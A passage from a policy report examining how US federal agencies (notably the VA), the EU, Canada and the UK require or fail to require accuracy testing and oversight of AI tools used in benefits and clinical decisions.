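However, an agency can't be confident that officials are reviewing independently unless it tests them. The benefits caseworkers in the experiment described earlier were free to ignore the chatbot, but its incorrect suggestions still misled many of them. An agency could therefore claim the exemption in good faith while its staff were following the AI's mistakes. OPM's template partly addresses this with an instruction to reconsider if tests or audits show that human review isn't working, but M-25-21 doesn't require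 an exempt agency to run those tests.

The exemption is also in tension with the purpose of buying the tool, which is to save time. OPM's conditions require officials to read the whole application package, which saves less time than reading only the summary. The more time the tool saves, the more an agency should suspect that its output has become a principal basis for decisions.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights non-profit, welcomed OPM's clear instructions. But he objected in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) that a tool can summarise and recommend candidates, which obviously affects who gets the job, without being subject to the minimum practices. OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, defended the memo as a correction for "overly cautious" agencies that treated any use of AI in hiring as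 high-impact.

The pilot exemption is easier to justify, since an agency cannot learn how staff will use a tool until some of them try it. But OMB does not limit how many people a pilot can involve or how long it can last, whereas NHS England limits scribe pilots to four months. Agencies must let affected people opt in or out, but only "when possible". A wrongful refusal harms an applicant as much in a pilot as after a full rollout. Agencies could avoid that risk by first testing the tool on past cases, or by hiding its output from the officials who decide current ones.

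Waivers are the hardest route. The Chief AI Officer must assess the specific system, report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. When an agency decides that a use presumed to be high-impact isn't, it must notify the Chief AI Officer in writing, and OMB sees the decision only if it asks. Agencies must publish summaries of both waivers and these decisions. Unsurprisingly, agencies reported 110 such decisions for 2025 and almost no waivers. One of the few waivers, at the Department of Energy, excused a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review, even though the department had classified the tool as not high-impact and so didn't need a waiver.

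### What agencies had done by the deadline

OMB gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to document the seven practices for each high-impact use or safely stop using the system. For its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done.

The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the requirements. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) filled in the safeguard fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that the independent review was incomplete.

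Other agencies reclassified systems as not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did so with a records management system, and its one remaining deployed high-impact use still did not meet all the requirements. The Department of Energy did so with two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Energy's change may have been correct, because a general office assistant need not be the basis for any significant decision, but the tools would have to be reclassified if staff began using them as the basis for one. Five departments, including Justice, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security, did not answer FedScoop or post an update.

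Homeland Security published its update in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes how the department used two of the routes above:

- Customs and Border Protection decided that a mobile identity tool for travellers was not high-impact after all. It gave no justification and erased the safeguard information it had previously published.
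- Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a licence plate tool back to pilot status, although the tool had been operational since September 2025. ICE also deleted the tool's safeguard fields, all of which had read "in-progress".

The same update contained better disclosures, such as ICE's entry for a translation tool, which identified the supplier and fully described the risks and the steps taken to reduce them. But the entry also showed that the tool, which staff use in immigration interviews, had been in operation since June 2025, although the previous inventory had listed it as not yet deployed.

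The deadline led some agencies to stop using AI systems or move them back to an earlier stage. But no agency in FedScoop's survey publicly attributed such a step to a poor test result. Instead, they described uses that lacked the required safeguards.

### What the inventory shows about testing

Agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses each year. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the 2025 total at 3,611. Agencies classified 445 of these (12%) as high-impact. OMB presumed another 110 to be high-impact, but agencies determined that they were not. The totals cover all kinds of AI but exclude the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies.

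AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a register built from OMB's published file, counts the safeguards that agencies reported for the 445 high-impact uses.

| Safeguard | In place | In progress | Not applicable | Not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | 45 | 82 | – | 318 |
| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | – | 317 |
| Independent review | 37 | 90 | – | 318 |
| Ongoing monitoring | 40 | 87 | – | 318 |
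| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |

Agencies reported completed testing for only 10% of high-impact uses. The other 90% are not necessarily violations, because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires safeguard information only for high-impact uses that are fully deployed. Agencies could leave those fields blank for systems in development or in pilots. The data may also lack details that some agencies added on their own websites around the deadline.

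Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked at least some of the required information. Such gaps are harder to excuse in systems already in use, although missing information about a test doesn't prove that nobody ran one. Anex-Ries told FedScoop that agencies had been working on similar requirements since March 2024, which gave them about two years to prepare.

The public learns very little from even a complete entry. OMB's form has a multiple-choice question on whether the agency has conducted testing, but no field for the number of cases, the error rate or the worst error. A reader cannot distinguish a test on 20 cases from one on 2,000. Adding those three fields would let agencies compare products and would take little work, since any agency that had run a proper test would already have the figures.

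Generative AI can be particularly hard to find in the inventory. Agencies may report common commercial uses collectively, and OMB's list of such uses includes summarising long reports, transcribing meetings and drafting documents. Agencies must still list a high-impact use individually, but they can do so only if someone notices that staff have begun to use a general assistant for consequential work.

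Agencies also vary widely in how they classify their uses. The VA labelled 215 of its 367 uses high-impact, while the Department of Health and Human Services labelled two of 447. Both have large health responsibilities, so differences in their missions probably do not explain the whole gap. Brookings found that agencies had downgraded 32 uses that they had flagged as rights- or safety-impacting the year before, including nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. For more than half of the 32, agencies again said that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. However, about 85% of the previously flagged uses that Brookings could match were labelled high-impact under the new rule.

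### Testing before a purchase

M-25-21 applies to AI that agencies build as well as AI they buy, and an agency could comply by testing a product after signing the contract. M-25-22 moves some of this work ahead of the contract. Before asking for bids, an agency should make an initial judgement on whether the system is likely to have high-impact uses. When practicable, it must tell bidders if a high-impact use is planned or reasonably likely. It should also require vendors to provide enough information for it to complete the impact assessment. The final contract must ensure that the agency can follow the seven practices.

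The rule about hidden test data, described earlier, covers independent evaluations during the contract, which might take place quarterly or twice a year. The data should also resemble real cases. OMB doesn't explicitly extend this rule to the test before award, when it would do most to prevent a bad purchase. An agency could use hidden data at both stages, which would also let it see whether performance had declined since it bought the product.

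The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) also allows the vendor to run the later evaluations when "most appropriate", provided the agency monitors them closely. The vendor would then handle the test data, which undermines the point of hiding it from the vendor. OMB's provision on updates is stronger, though only a recommendation. It encourages agencies to require vendors to meet performance standards before releasing a new version, or to restore the old version if the new one falls short. This resembles the change control plans that the FDA agrees with device makers.

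M-25-22 covers contracts that agencies put out to bid from 30 September 2025, and older contracts only when an agency renews or extends them. Agencies bought many of the systems they now use before that date.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 13 of those older AI purchases for *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), published on 13 April. They came from the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency. The contracts dated from September 2018 to February 2025, so the findings show the problems M-25-22 was meant to address, not how well it has worked. GAO chose the cases for their variety, and they don't represent federal purchases as a whole.

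Officials at all four agencies, and at the Department of Commerce, told GAO they had trouble deciding how to test AI before and after awarding a contract. Staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal body for measurement standards, said well-defined, universal tests don't exist yet because AI services are varied and complex. The lack of such tests supports OMB's decision not to set a single error rate, but an agency doesn't need a universal test to check a summarising tool against its own case files.

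A shortage of experts made testing harder. The VA team buying software to help assess veterans' benefit claims struggled to decide how to score bids because it lacked technical expertise. The choice of contract could also prevent testing. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used an existing contract to meet its deadlines when it bought a generative AI tool to help communities write plans for reducing disaster risk. It then found that it could not require the vendor to test the tool after award.

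Two programmes found workable testing methods. The team behind Maven, a military system that analyses imagery to identify possible targets, gave small contracts to several vendors and tested their products before committing to larger purchases. GSA is testing the reliability of leading models before it awards multi-year contracts for USAi, a platform that gives agencies access to several chatbots. It repeats the tests over time, partly to judge whether new versions justify their often much higher prices. GSA's tests help an agency choose a model but cannot replace a test on the agency's own task. The government-wide deals GSA announced with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in August 2025 cannot replace that test either.

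GAO's review includes one case in which an evaluation stopped a product. The VA had bought SoKat, a system that searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thinking so that crisis staff could respond. In January 2023 it retired the system before full use, after officials concluded that SoKat did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost. The VA did more than Ontario by making this comparison and acting on it. But the officials did not record what they had learned, even though the department had several other AI purchases for suicide prevention.

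FEMA lost useful evidence in a similar way. Its staff noticed that a system for assessing disaster damage from aerial images was poor at telling types of dwelling apart, and they expected more errors in regions unlike those in its training data. They told the vendor but did not document the problem. FEMA kept the vendor for another 12 months, during which staff elsewhere could have used the system without knowing about its weaknesses. By February 2026 the agency had retired both this system and the planning tool.

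None of the four agencies whose purchases GAO reviewed required staff to record lessons from buying AI. GAO recommended that all four do so and send the lessons to a shared repository run by GSA, and all four agreed. Other federal buyers could then use the repository to avoid repeating a failed purchase. Under M-25-22, however, only executive branch agencies can use it, so a state benefits office or public hospital considering the same product would not see the lessons.

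## Chat tools for clinicians at the US Department of Veterans Affairs

The federal duty to test AI applies only to uses that an agency classifies as high-impact. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care to about 9 million veterans, gave that label to its AI scribe but not to two general chat tools that its staff were using to write similar clinical notes.

Most of the evidence comes from VA's Office of Inspector General (OIG), the department's independent watchdog. VA OIG's *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a short warning, issued on 15 January, about the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), VA's health service. The full report, VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), followed on 11 June. The inspectors interviewed leaders and read internal documents but did not check clinical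 notes for errors, so they could identify missing safeguards but not how many patients, if any, were harmed.

### One task under two sets of rules

VA lets staff enter patient information into VA GPT, which it built, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. A clinician pastes in clinical material, such as the transcript of a visit, along with a prompt telling the tool what to write. The clinician can then copy the result into the patient's record or use it to help decide on treatment.

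| | Ambient AI Scribe | VA GPT and Copilot Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Source material | The conversation, which the tool records | Text that the clinician pastes in |
| Instructions to the model | Built into the product | Written by the clinician or borrowed from a colleague |
| VA's classification | High-impact | Not high-impact |
| Federal testing before use | Required | Not required |

The inspectors found no way to measure how often clinicians used the chat tools for patient care. Their best evidence was an app in which staff shared prompts. Of the 135 prompts, 79 were clinical: 56 for drafting notes, 17 for summarising a patient's care and six for other purposes. Staff volunteered these prompts, so the counts don't show how many notes the tools produced. Some news outlets reported more than 15,000 users, but Bureaucracy Times' *The VA Said Its Chatbots Were Like Search Engines* (2026) suggests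 they added together the active users of two online discussion sites. Some people may have been counted twice, and some may never treat a patient.

VA's leaders almost certainly knew about the clinical use. The Chief AI Officer's team ran the site that hosted the prompt app, and VA gave staff training and written instructions on using VA GPT for clinical documentation.

The department's published case for VA GPT is based on time savings, cost and job satisfaction. According to its AI strategy, *Building the Future* (2025), more than 100,000 employees had access, users reported saving two to three hours a week, and 70% of respondents said the tool improved their job satisfaction. VA puts the cost at $1.25 per user per month, or about 12 cents for each hour saved. At that price, almost any time saving looks like good value if errors are ignored, and the strategy gives no accuracy figure for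 the tool.

### Prompts that nobody tested

VA did not centrally evaluate the prompts or the resulting output, although the wording of a prompt can change how many errors a note contains. The inspectors cite the study by Asgari and colleagues described earlier, in which some versions of one system made far more major errors than others. A VA clinician who writes a new prompt in effect creates another version, with an unknown error rate. VA offered tips on writing prompts but did not prescribe any specific prompts, and its guidance on the clinical use of VA GPT was still a draft.

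The inspectors suggested an organised effort to refine prompts and test their error rates. By the estimate used for Ontario, checking 299 notes takes about 50 hours of clinicians' time, so checking that many for each of the 56 note-writing prompts would take about 2,800 hours. VA could instead approve five good prompts for common types of visit and test those in about 250 hours. It would need to repeat the tests when the tools changed. Copilot Chat, for example, has gained web search since the review, which gives it more current information but may also bring outside material into a note that should describe only one patient.

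The inspectors used Copilot Chat themselves to review interview transcripts and other evidence. They used standardised prompts that colleagues had reviewed and evaluated, and they checked the output against the source material. VA could have asked its clinicians to work in much the same way.

### VA's argument and the federal definition

VA's leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and stressed that each user was responsible for the result. A VA official told the federal technology news site Nextgov/FCW that "clinicians only use AI as a support tool" and that staff always make the decisions about care (*VA's AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says*).

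VA could also point to some existing safeguards. Harris (2025) reported in *Veterans Affairs*, testimony to Congress for the Government Accountability Office, that VA had issued guidelines on appropriate use, trained staff to protect federal information, and banned them from entering sensitive data into public chatbots. Withdrawing the approved tools might have pushed some clinicians towards public chatbots. Kimberly McManus, VA's acting chief AI officer, says in GovCIO's *VA Moves AI Beyond Pilots to Improve Veteran Care* that there is also a "risk of not deploying technology".

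These are reasonable arguments for offering the tools, but weaker arguments for exempting their clinical use from testing. VA OIG called the search-engine comparison flawed because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chat tool writes new text. A clinician can see the source of a search result but may have no sign that a drafted note is missing something.

The federal definition gives VA more room to argue that the chat tools are not high-impact, because it covers only AI whose output is a principal basis for a significant decision. VA could say that a note only records decisions a clinician has already made, but that would apply equally to the scribe, whose notes clinicians also review before signing, and VA classed the scribe as high-impact. The official's point about human decisions would also apply to the scribe, and the federal rule covers some uses in which a person makes the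 final decision.

The 17 prompts for summarising care fit the definition better than the 56 for writing notes. If a doctor chooses a treatment after reading an AI summary instead of the full record, the summary may well be a principal basis for that choice. The inspectors' own exemption for Copilot Chat shows which uses the definition might exclude. They said they never use AI as the principal basis for decisions, and they had checked its output against the sources.

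VA is right that a general tool isn't high-impact every time someone uses it. Testing VA GPT as a medical product before anyone could draft an email with it would be wasteful. But the federal rule classifies uses, so VA could have labelled clinical notes and summaries as high-impact without labelling email drafting. It had already labelled its public website's chatbot as high-impact, according to Air Force Times.

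VA was under federal pressure to move quickly. One VA AI leader told the inspectors that the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". The White House budget office had told agencies in a memorandum to remove unnecessary bureaucratic requirements, but it had also required safeguards in proportion to the risk. Charles Worthington, then VA's AI chief, seems to have understood that safeguards were still required. The day after the memorandum came out, he told colleagues that it kept many of the old requirements in a "slimmed down" form, according to an email later published by the ACLU (2025), a civil liberties group.

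### Why an empty search proves little

VHA staff report medical errors and near misses through a system that VA shares with the Department of Defense. The system receives about 180,000 reports a year. The inspectors searched it for mentions of AI and found none.

That result offers little reassurance because people filing reports did not routinely note when AI had played a part. The reporting system had no category for AI, and VA had no way to identify AI-written notes afterwards. A safety manager might record that a patient received the wrong drug without knowing that a chat tool had put the drug in the note. The AI lead at VA's National Center for Patient Safety told the inspectors, "We don't have the best answer yet."

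A search that finds no reports mentioning AI could be consistent with either no injuries or hundreds, as an example with invented numbers shows. If errors in AI-drafted notes injured 200 veterans in a year, staff reported half of the injuries, and each report had a 1 in 100 chance of mentioning AI, there would be a 37% chance that none of the 100 reports mentioned it. If each report had only a 1 in 1,000 chance, that figure would rise to about 90%.

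The search result is also suspicious because VA had listed 227 uses of AI in 2024, many of them medical. If none of the reports mentioned any of these systems, even as a possible cause, the most likely explanation is that staff rarely record AI's role.

The lack of labels also prevents VA from correcting errors once it discovers them. If a popular prompt turned out to drop drug allergies from notes, VA could not find the affected patients. Details missing from a veteran's medical record can also affect the veteran's benefits, according to a VA manager in *How the country's largest health system is scaling ambient AI at speed* (2026), a sponsored article in Becker's Hospital Review.

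VA could ask clinicians to tick a box or add a standard phrase when they use AI, though busy staff would sometimes forget. If it keeps the chat tools' output, it could compare that text with later notes. The comparison would catch text that clinicians pasted in unchanged but miss text they had heavily rewritten. It would also miss cases where a doctor read a summary and acted on it without copying anything. VA would need a log linking each use to a patient to identify those cases.

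Labelling should be easier for the scribe, because software that inserts a note into the record can also mark it as AI-drafted. VA's *Ambient Scribe Enterprise IDIQ* (2025), a request for information from suppliers, asked for drafts to go into the record automatically, without copying and pasting.

Patient safety staff might have raised these problems earlier, but VA's AI teams did not coordinate with them when they introduced the chat tools. The safety centre's AI lead reported only one meeting with VHA's Digital Health Office about AI. In 2025 the centre asked the Defense Health Agency, its partner in the reporting system, to add AI to the list of causes, but no formal decision followed. VA OIG found that an informal collaboration drove VA's work on AI in health care, and that the National AI Institute, one of the two teams involved, had three staff.

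### What testing the scribe received

VA put the scribe through more checks than the chat tools, but the public documents contain few results. VA first held a competition. According to Fierce Healthcare's *VA plans to roll out Abridge and Knowtex AI tech*, companies demonstrated their scribes in a VA environment at an innovation centre in Orlando, and VA selected Abridge and Knowtex. OrangeSlices AI's *VA Digital Health Office inks contract for AI-enabled COTS Scribe Solution* describes the resulting contracts as pilots for "test and evaluation in live VA environments".

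By mid-2026 about 4,000 VA staff were using the scribe, according to GovCIO's *VA Expands AI Footprint With 367 Use Cases Across Enterprise*. In September, *VA to gradually expand medical AI scribe following successful pilots* (Robles, 2026) reported plans for a wider rollout. Abridge then announced that it had won a place on a multi-supplier contract worth up to $775.7 million over five years. Its scribe was already in more than 75 VA medical centres, according to *Abridge Wins Seat on $775.7M VA Enterprise Contract* (Pennic, 2026).

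None of these accounts includes an error rate from the pilots or the result that would have counted as failure. The request for information required products to produce a draft within two minutes and to be already in use with patients. It set no maximum error rate, although the attached technical documents may have. An Abridge manager says in the sponsored Becker's article that a national VA team audits a sample of notes and consistently ranks the company first, but a ranking shows only how Abridge compares with its competitors.

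The best public evidence comes from a study led by VHA researchers. University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes how 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five simulated primary care visits. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. Some recordings were harder to follow. NEJM Clinician mentions accents in two, background noise in one and face masks in one.

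The human notes scored higher than the AI notes in all five cases. The gap was largest in a back pain case, where human notes averaged 43.8 out of 50 and AI notes averaged 20.3, according to The Hospitalist. In a chest pain case, the scores were 42.2 and 34.8, according to epocrates.

This was a stronger test than Ontario's because it had blinded raters and a comparison group. However, the scores measure the quality of the notes, not the harm their errors could do, and the clinicians may have taken more care than they would at the end of a busy day. The researchers did not name the products, so the published results don't show how Abridge or Knowtex performed. The study appeared on 17 April 2026, 11 days after VA's deadline for bids on the large contract (VA, *Ambient Scribe Enterprise IDIQ*, 2026). VA may have had the results earlier, but there is no public evidence of whether they affected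 its choice.

### Changes due by April 2027

The inspectors made three recommendations to the head of VHA, who set April 2027 as the target for all of them.

| Recommendation | VA's answer | Planned action |
|---|---|---|
| Define permitted clinical uses of the chat tools, who oversees them and how to reduce the risks | Agreed in principle | Guidance covering tests before deployment, monitoring, training and penalties for misuse |
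| Evaluate whether the scribe's safeguards should apply to the chat tools | Agreed | Guidance to ensure initial and continuing quality checks when staff use general tools in clinical work |
| Add AI risks to patient safety programmes and train staff to report them | Agreed | Tracking of AI incidents in the reporting system, and teaching materials |

In its second answer, VA promised quality checks, although the inspectors had asked only for an evaluation. But VA did not promise to class clinical use of the chat tools as high-impact or to set a maximum error rate. Its plans also do not limit clinicians to tested prompts before the new rules arrive, which could be 15 months after the inspectors' first warning.

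VA acted on some points before the full report came out. After the January memo, VA gave the patient safety centre a seat on a committee that assesses AI, and the centre planned to work with the Defense Health Agency to add an AI category to the reporting system. In May, VA said it had put patient safety information into the support materials for its next generative AI tools.

Less is public about progress since June. In July the web page for VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* still marked all three recommendations as open. Bureaucracy Times reports that the under secretary who signed VA's response resigned effective 6 July, and that Worthington had announced his departure in March. In September McManus said VA would soon introduce more AI tools to reduce time spent on internal processes. If clinicians can use those tools, they may get them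 before VA has decided what clinicians can do with the current ones.

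## The rules of the European Union, Canada and the United Kingdom

VA left its chat tools untested partly because it held that clinicians, not software, made the decisions. Suppliers and agencies in the European Union, Canada and the United Kingdom can make the same argument, with different results. Canada's rule covers even software that only assists an official. Draft EU guidance exempts some of that software, and the UK relies mostly on guidance that departments don't have to follow.

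A hypothetical tool helps to compare the three sets of rules. It reads the file on a disability benefit claim, perhaps 40 pages of forms and medical reports, and writes a one-page summary for the caseworker who decides the claim. Suppose a test on 200 past claims shows that the tool saves 25 minutes per claim and that 97% of its statements match the file, but that four summaries (2%) omit evidence that would have changed the award. If the agency decides 100,000 claims a year and caseworkers catch half of these omissions, about 1,000 people a year could get the wrong decision.

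### High-risk AI in the European Union

The main requirements of the EU's 2024 AI Act apply to high-risk AI, which includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and systems that help officials examine asylum applications.

Most of the evidence has to come from the provider, which is the firm or public body that develops a system or sells it under its own name. Under the text published by the Council of the EU (2024), the provider has three main duties before sale:

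- **Risk management (Article 9):** identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance.
- **Human oversight (Article 14):** design the system so that people can understand its limits, resist automation bias, override its output and stop it.
- **Accuracy (Article 15):** achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and state that level in the instructions.

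Requiring a threshold in advance goes further than the US federal rule, which lets an agency decide what is good enough after testing. But the EU lets the provider choose the threshold. The invented tool could pass if its provider tolerated serious omissions in 3% of summaries, but not if the limit were 1%. For benefits systems, the provider also checks its own compliance, with no outside body involved. Smuha's *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* explains that a provider that follows the EU's harmonised technical standards is presumed to comply with the Act.

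The public body using the system must assign trained people to oversee it and monitor how it performs. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27* also requires the body to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. The assessment describes how the body will use the system, whom the system could harm and how, who will oversee it, and what happens if things go wrong. The body then sends the results to the national regulator. It doesn't have to run any tests for the assessment, and no finding obliges it to drop the system.

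An agency can also become the provider itself, for example by adapting a general chat assistant to judge eligibility. The original developer must then normally share documentation and give access for testing. Under the amended Act, however, the developer is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, and the agency would then have to produce the evidence with much less help.

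### When a summary counts as preparation

A system on the high-risk list can still avoid these duties. The European Commission's *Article 6* page gives four grounds for exemption, any one of which is enough:

1. The system performs a narrow procedural task.
2. It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
3. It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper review.
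4. It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

A system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their health or finances, never qualifies.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) applies these grounds to benefits work.

| What the system does | Draft classification | Main reason |
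|---|---|---|
| Recommends whether to grant unemployment benefit | High-risk | It evaluates eligibility |
| Flags possible fraud for a case handler to investigate | High-risk | A flag can delay or stop a benefit |
| Answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular claim | High-risk | The answers materially influence the decision |
| Answers factual questions, such as the applicant's age | Exempt | It only presents existing facts, which the handler must review |
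| Summarises medical reports for a decision on healthcare benefits | Exempt | It only summarises, and the handler must review the relevant information in the reports |
| Transcribes and summarises an interview with an applicant | Exempt | The handler was present and can check the summary |

The invented tool closely resembles the medical report example, so it would probably be exempt. Its provider would then not have to produce the evidence on risk, accuracy or oversight that the Act otherwise requires, and the agency would not have to assess the tool's impact on fundamental rights.

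This result fits poorly with the European Commission's own principles. The Commission wants the exemptions read narrowly and states that a provider cannot make a system low-risk simply by requiring human involvement. It would also deny the procedural exemption to a visa tool that hides documents or labels them "useful" or "less useful". Leaving something out of a summary involves a similar judgement, and in four of the 200 test cases the summary left out the decisive evidence.

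The Commission's safeguard is that caseworkers review the original reports. They will find most of what the summary missed if they read the file as carefully as before, but this will take up much of the 25 minutes saved. Checking only the statements in the summary will preserve the saving but miss the omissions.

The tool would lose the exemption if it did slightly more. A line such as "the claimant can probably walk 200 metres" evaluates the person's health and may amount to profiling. If the tool recommended an award, it would clearly be evaluating eligibility. The Commission also treats connected systems as one, so the tool would be high-risk too if its summaries fed a separate program that scores claims.

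The provider decides for itself whether an exemption applies. It must document its reasons before sale, give them to regulators on request and register the system in an EU database. Since a 2026 amendment, the public entry no longer has to include a summary of those reasons, so an outsider can see which ground the provider relied on but not why it thought that ground applied. The European Commission's draft *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) were open for consultation until 23 July 2026, and the Commission could still change the examples in them.

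### Deadlines in 2027, 2028 and 2030

The European Union's duties on high-risk systems have not started. The same amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The EU said it postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

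Systems already on the market get more time. Their providers generally have to comply only after a significant change to the design, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Whether a system counts as already on the market depends on when its type and model was first sold. A supplier that made its first sale in November 2027 could keep selling the same design, and an agency that bought it in early 2028 could use it for more than two years before the high-risk duties applied.

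Generative AI suppliers may benefit less from this than other suppliers because they often replace their underlying models. That depends on whether a new language model counts as a significant design change, which the amendment doesn't specify.

### Contract clauses with a blank for accuracy

Public buyers can demand the same evidence by contract before the law requires it. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) turns most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems into promises by the supplier. The clauses are voluntary, and the Commission describes them as a working document that doesn't reflect its official position.

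The supplier must test the system before delivery against metrics and thresholds defined in advance, in the buyer's own environment if the buyer asks. The annex on accuracy contains a single instruction: "Describe here the required levels of accuracy." The clauses therefore let a buyer set a passing threshold but include no guidance on choosing one.

An agency buying the invented tool could require the supplier to show, on past claims it has never seen, that no more than one summary in 200 omits evidence that would change the award. By the formula used for Ontario's scribes, 598 summaries without such an omission would establish this with 95% confidence. Checking them at half an hour each would take about 300 hours, less than 1% of the more than 40,000 hours the tool is supposed to save each year.

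As in Ontario, a much smaller sample would be enough to reject a bad tool. A tool that just met the limit would have only about a 2% chance of making four or more such omissions in 200 summaries.

Without a number in the annex, the supplier has a lot of discretion. It judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, carries out its own conformity assessment and tells the buyer when the system is ready. The buyer can audit the supplier once a year, or after a substantial modification, and can publish the conclusions. A supplier that fails to fix defects by the buyer's deadline is in default. These powers are useful, but an auditor can't easily call a 2% omission rate a defect if the parties haven't agreed a limit.

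Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, calls the 2025 update "really minor" and complains that its commentary has little on how to apply the clauses. The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* includes a lighter version for AI that isn't high-risk. A buyer of an exempt summarising tool might use that version by default, although it is free to use the stricter one.

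### Canada's four impact levels

Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the Treasury Board issued in 2019 and has since revised, binds most federal departments. It is an internal government policy, not a statute. It does not bind provinces, so it did not apply to Ontario's purchase of AI scribes.

The Directive covers technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement. The Treasury Board Secretariat's guide to generative AI gives summarising a client's data as an example of assistance, because a summary can affect how an official views the case. Departments therefore could not exempt the hypothetical tool by arguing that a caseworker makes the decision.

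Before a system goes into production, the department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire with about 65 questions on risk and 41 on measures to reduce it. The risk questions include how vulnerable the clients are, how long the effects of a decision last and whether the department can reverse them. The total risk points, as a share of the maximum, determine the impact level.

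| Level | Share of maximum score | Likely impact | Outside review | Final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none | None | Software may decide | None |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, probably reversible | At least one expert | Software may decide | None |
| III | 51–75% | High, hard to reverse | At least one expert | A person must decide | The department's top official |
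| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible | At least two experts | A person must decide | The Treasury Board |

From level II up, the department must publish the expert review or a plain-language summary of it, and analyse how the system could affect people of different genders and backgrounds. Publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal can replace the expert review. Levels III and IV also require staff training and a contingency plan in case the system fails.

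A department that earns at least 80% of the points for risk reduction can take 15% off its risk score. If the invented tool scored 54% of the maximum, it would start at level III. The discount would lower its score to about 46%, putting it at level II, where it would no longer need the top official's approval. Departments earn many of the risk-reduction points for having a process, such as a documented way of testing data for bias, regardless of what the process found. The four serious omissions would probably not change the score.

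Arguing that a system only assists human decision-makers makes less difference in Canada than in the EU. A partially automated system receives fewer risk points than a fully automated one, which could move a borderline system down a level, but the Directive would still apply.

At every level, the department must test the data and the model for unintended bias before launch and monitor the results afterwards. It must tell people how to challenge a decision, and publish information on how effective and efficient the system is. If it buys proprietary software, it must keep the right to access and test the software for audits and investigations. But the Directive sets no minimum accuracy, and it doesn't require the outside expert to run the system on test cases. An expert could judge the plans for the invented tool sensible without seeing any of its summaries.

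Compliance is hard to measure from outside. In 2024 a research team led by Joanna Redden at Western University published a register of 303 automated tools in the Canadian government, when departments had published only 18 impact assessments. The gap overstates the number of breaches, because many of the tools don't contribute to decisions about individual clients and some are older than the Directive. But it still suggests that departments had either missed some systems or decided that the Directive did not cover them.

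### Guidance and transparency in the United Kingdom

The UK has no general equivalent of the EU's Act or Canada's Directive. A department that buys AI has to combine several documents, most of which are only advice.

| Source | Status | Evidence it calls for | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Playbook for the UK Government* (2025) | Guidance | Full testing, meaningful human control and regular checks | Before and after deployment |
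| *Guidelines for AI procurement* (2020) | Guidance | An assessment of the system's likely impact | At the start of a purchase and at later decision points |
| *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2024) | Guidance | A comparison with what would have happened without the tool | Ideally planned before rollout |
| Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | Mandatory policy for central departments and some other public bodies | A public record of the tool's purpose, data, performance, oversight and risks | No deadline tied to the purchase |
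| Equality and data protection law | Binding | Consideration of the effects on protected groups, and an assessment of high-risk uses of personal data | Before use |

The evaluation guidance recommends the strongest evidence of the five. It covers randomised trials and other ways of building a comparison group, which could show whether the hypothetical tool increases or reduces the number of wrong decisions. Departments are not legally required to run such a trial.

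Equality law can force a public body to produce evidence. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police over its use of live facial recognition, partly because the force had not taken reasonable steps to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. The supplier had kept details of its training data confidential, but the court did not accept that as an excuse. A benefits department could face a similar challenge if its tool summarised some groups' claims less accurately than others'. But the law concerns unequal treatment, so a tool that was equally inaccurate for every group might not breach it.

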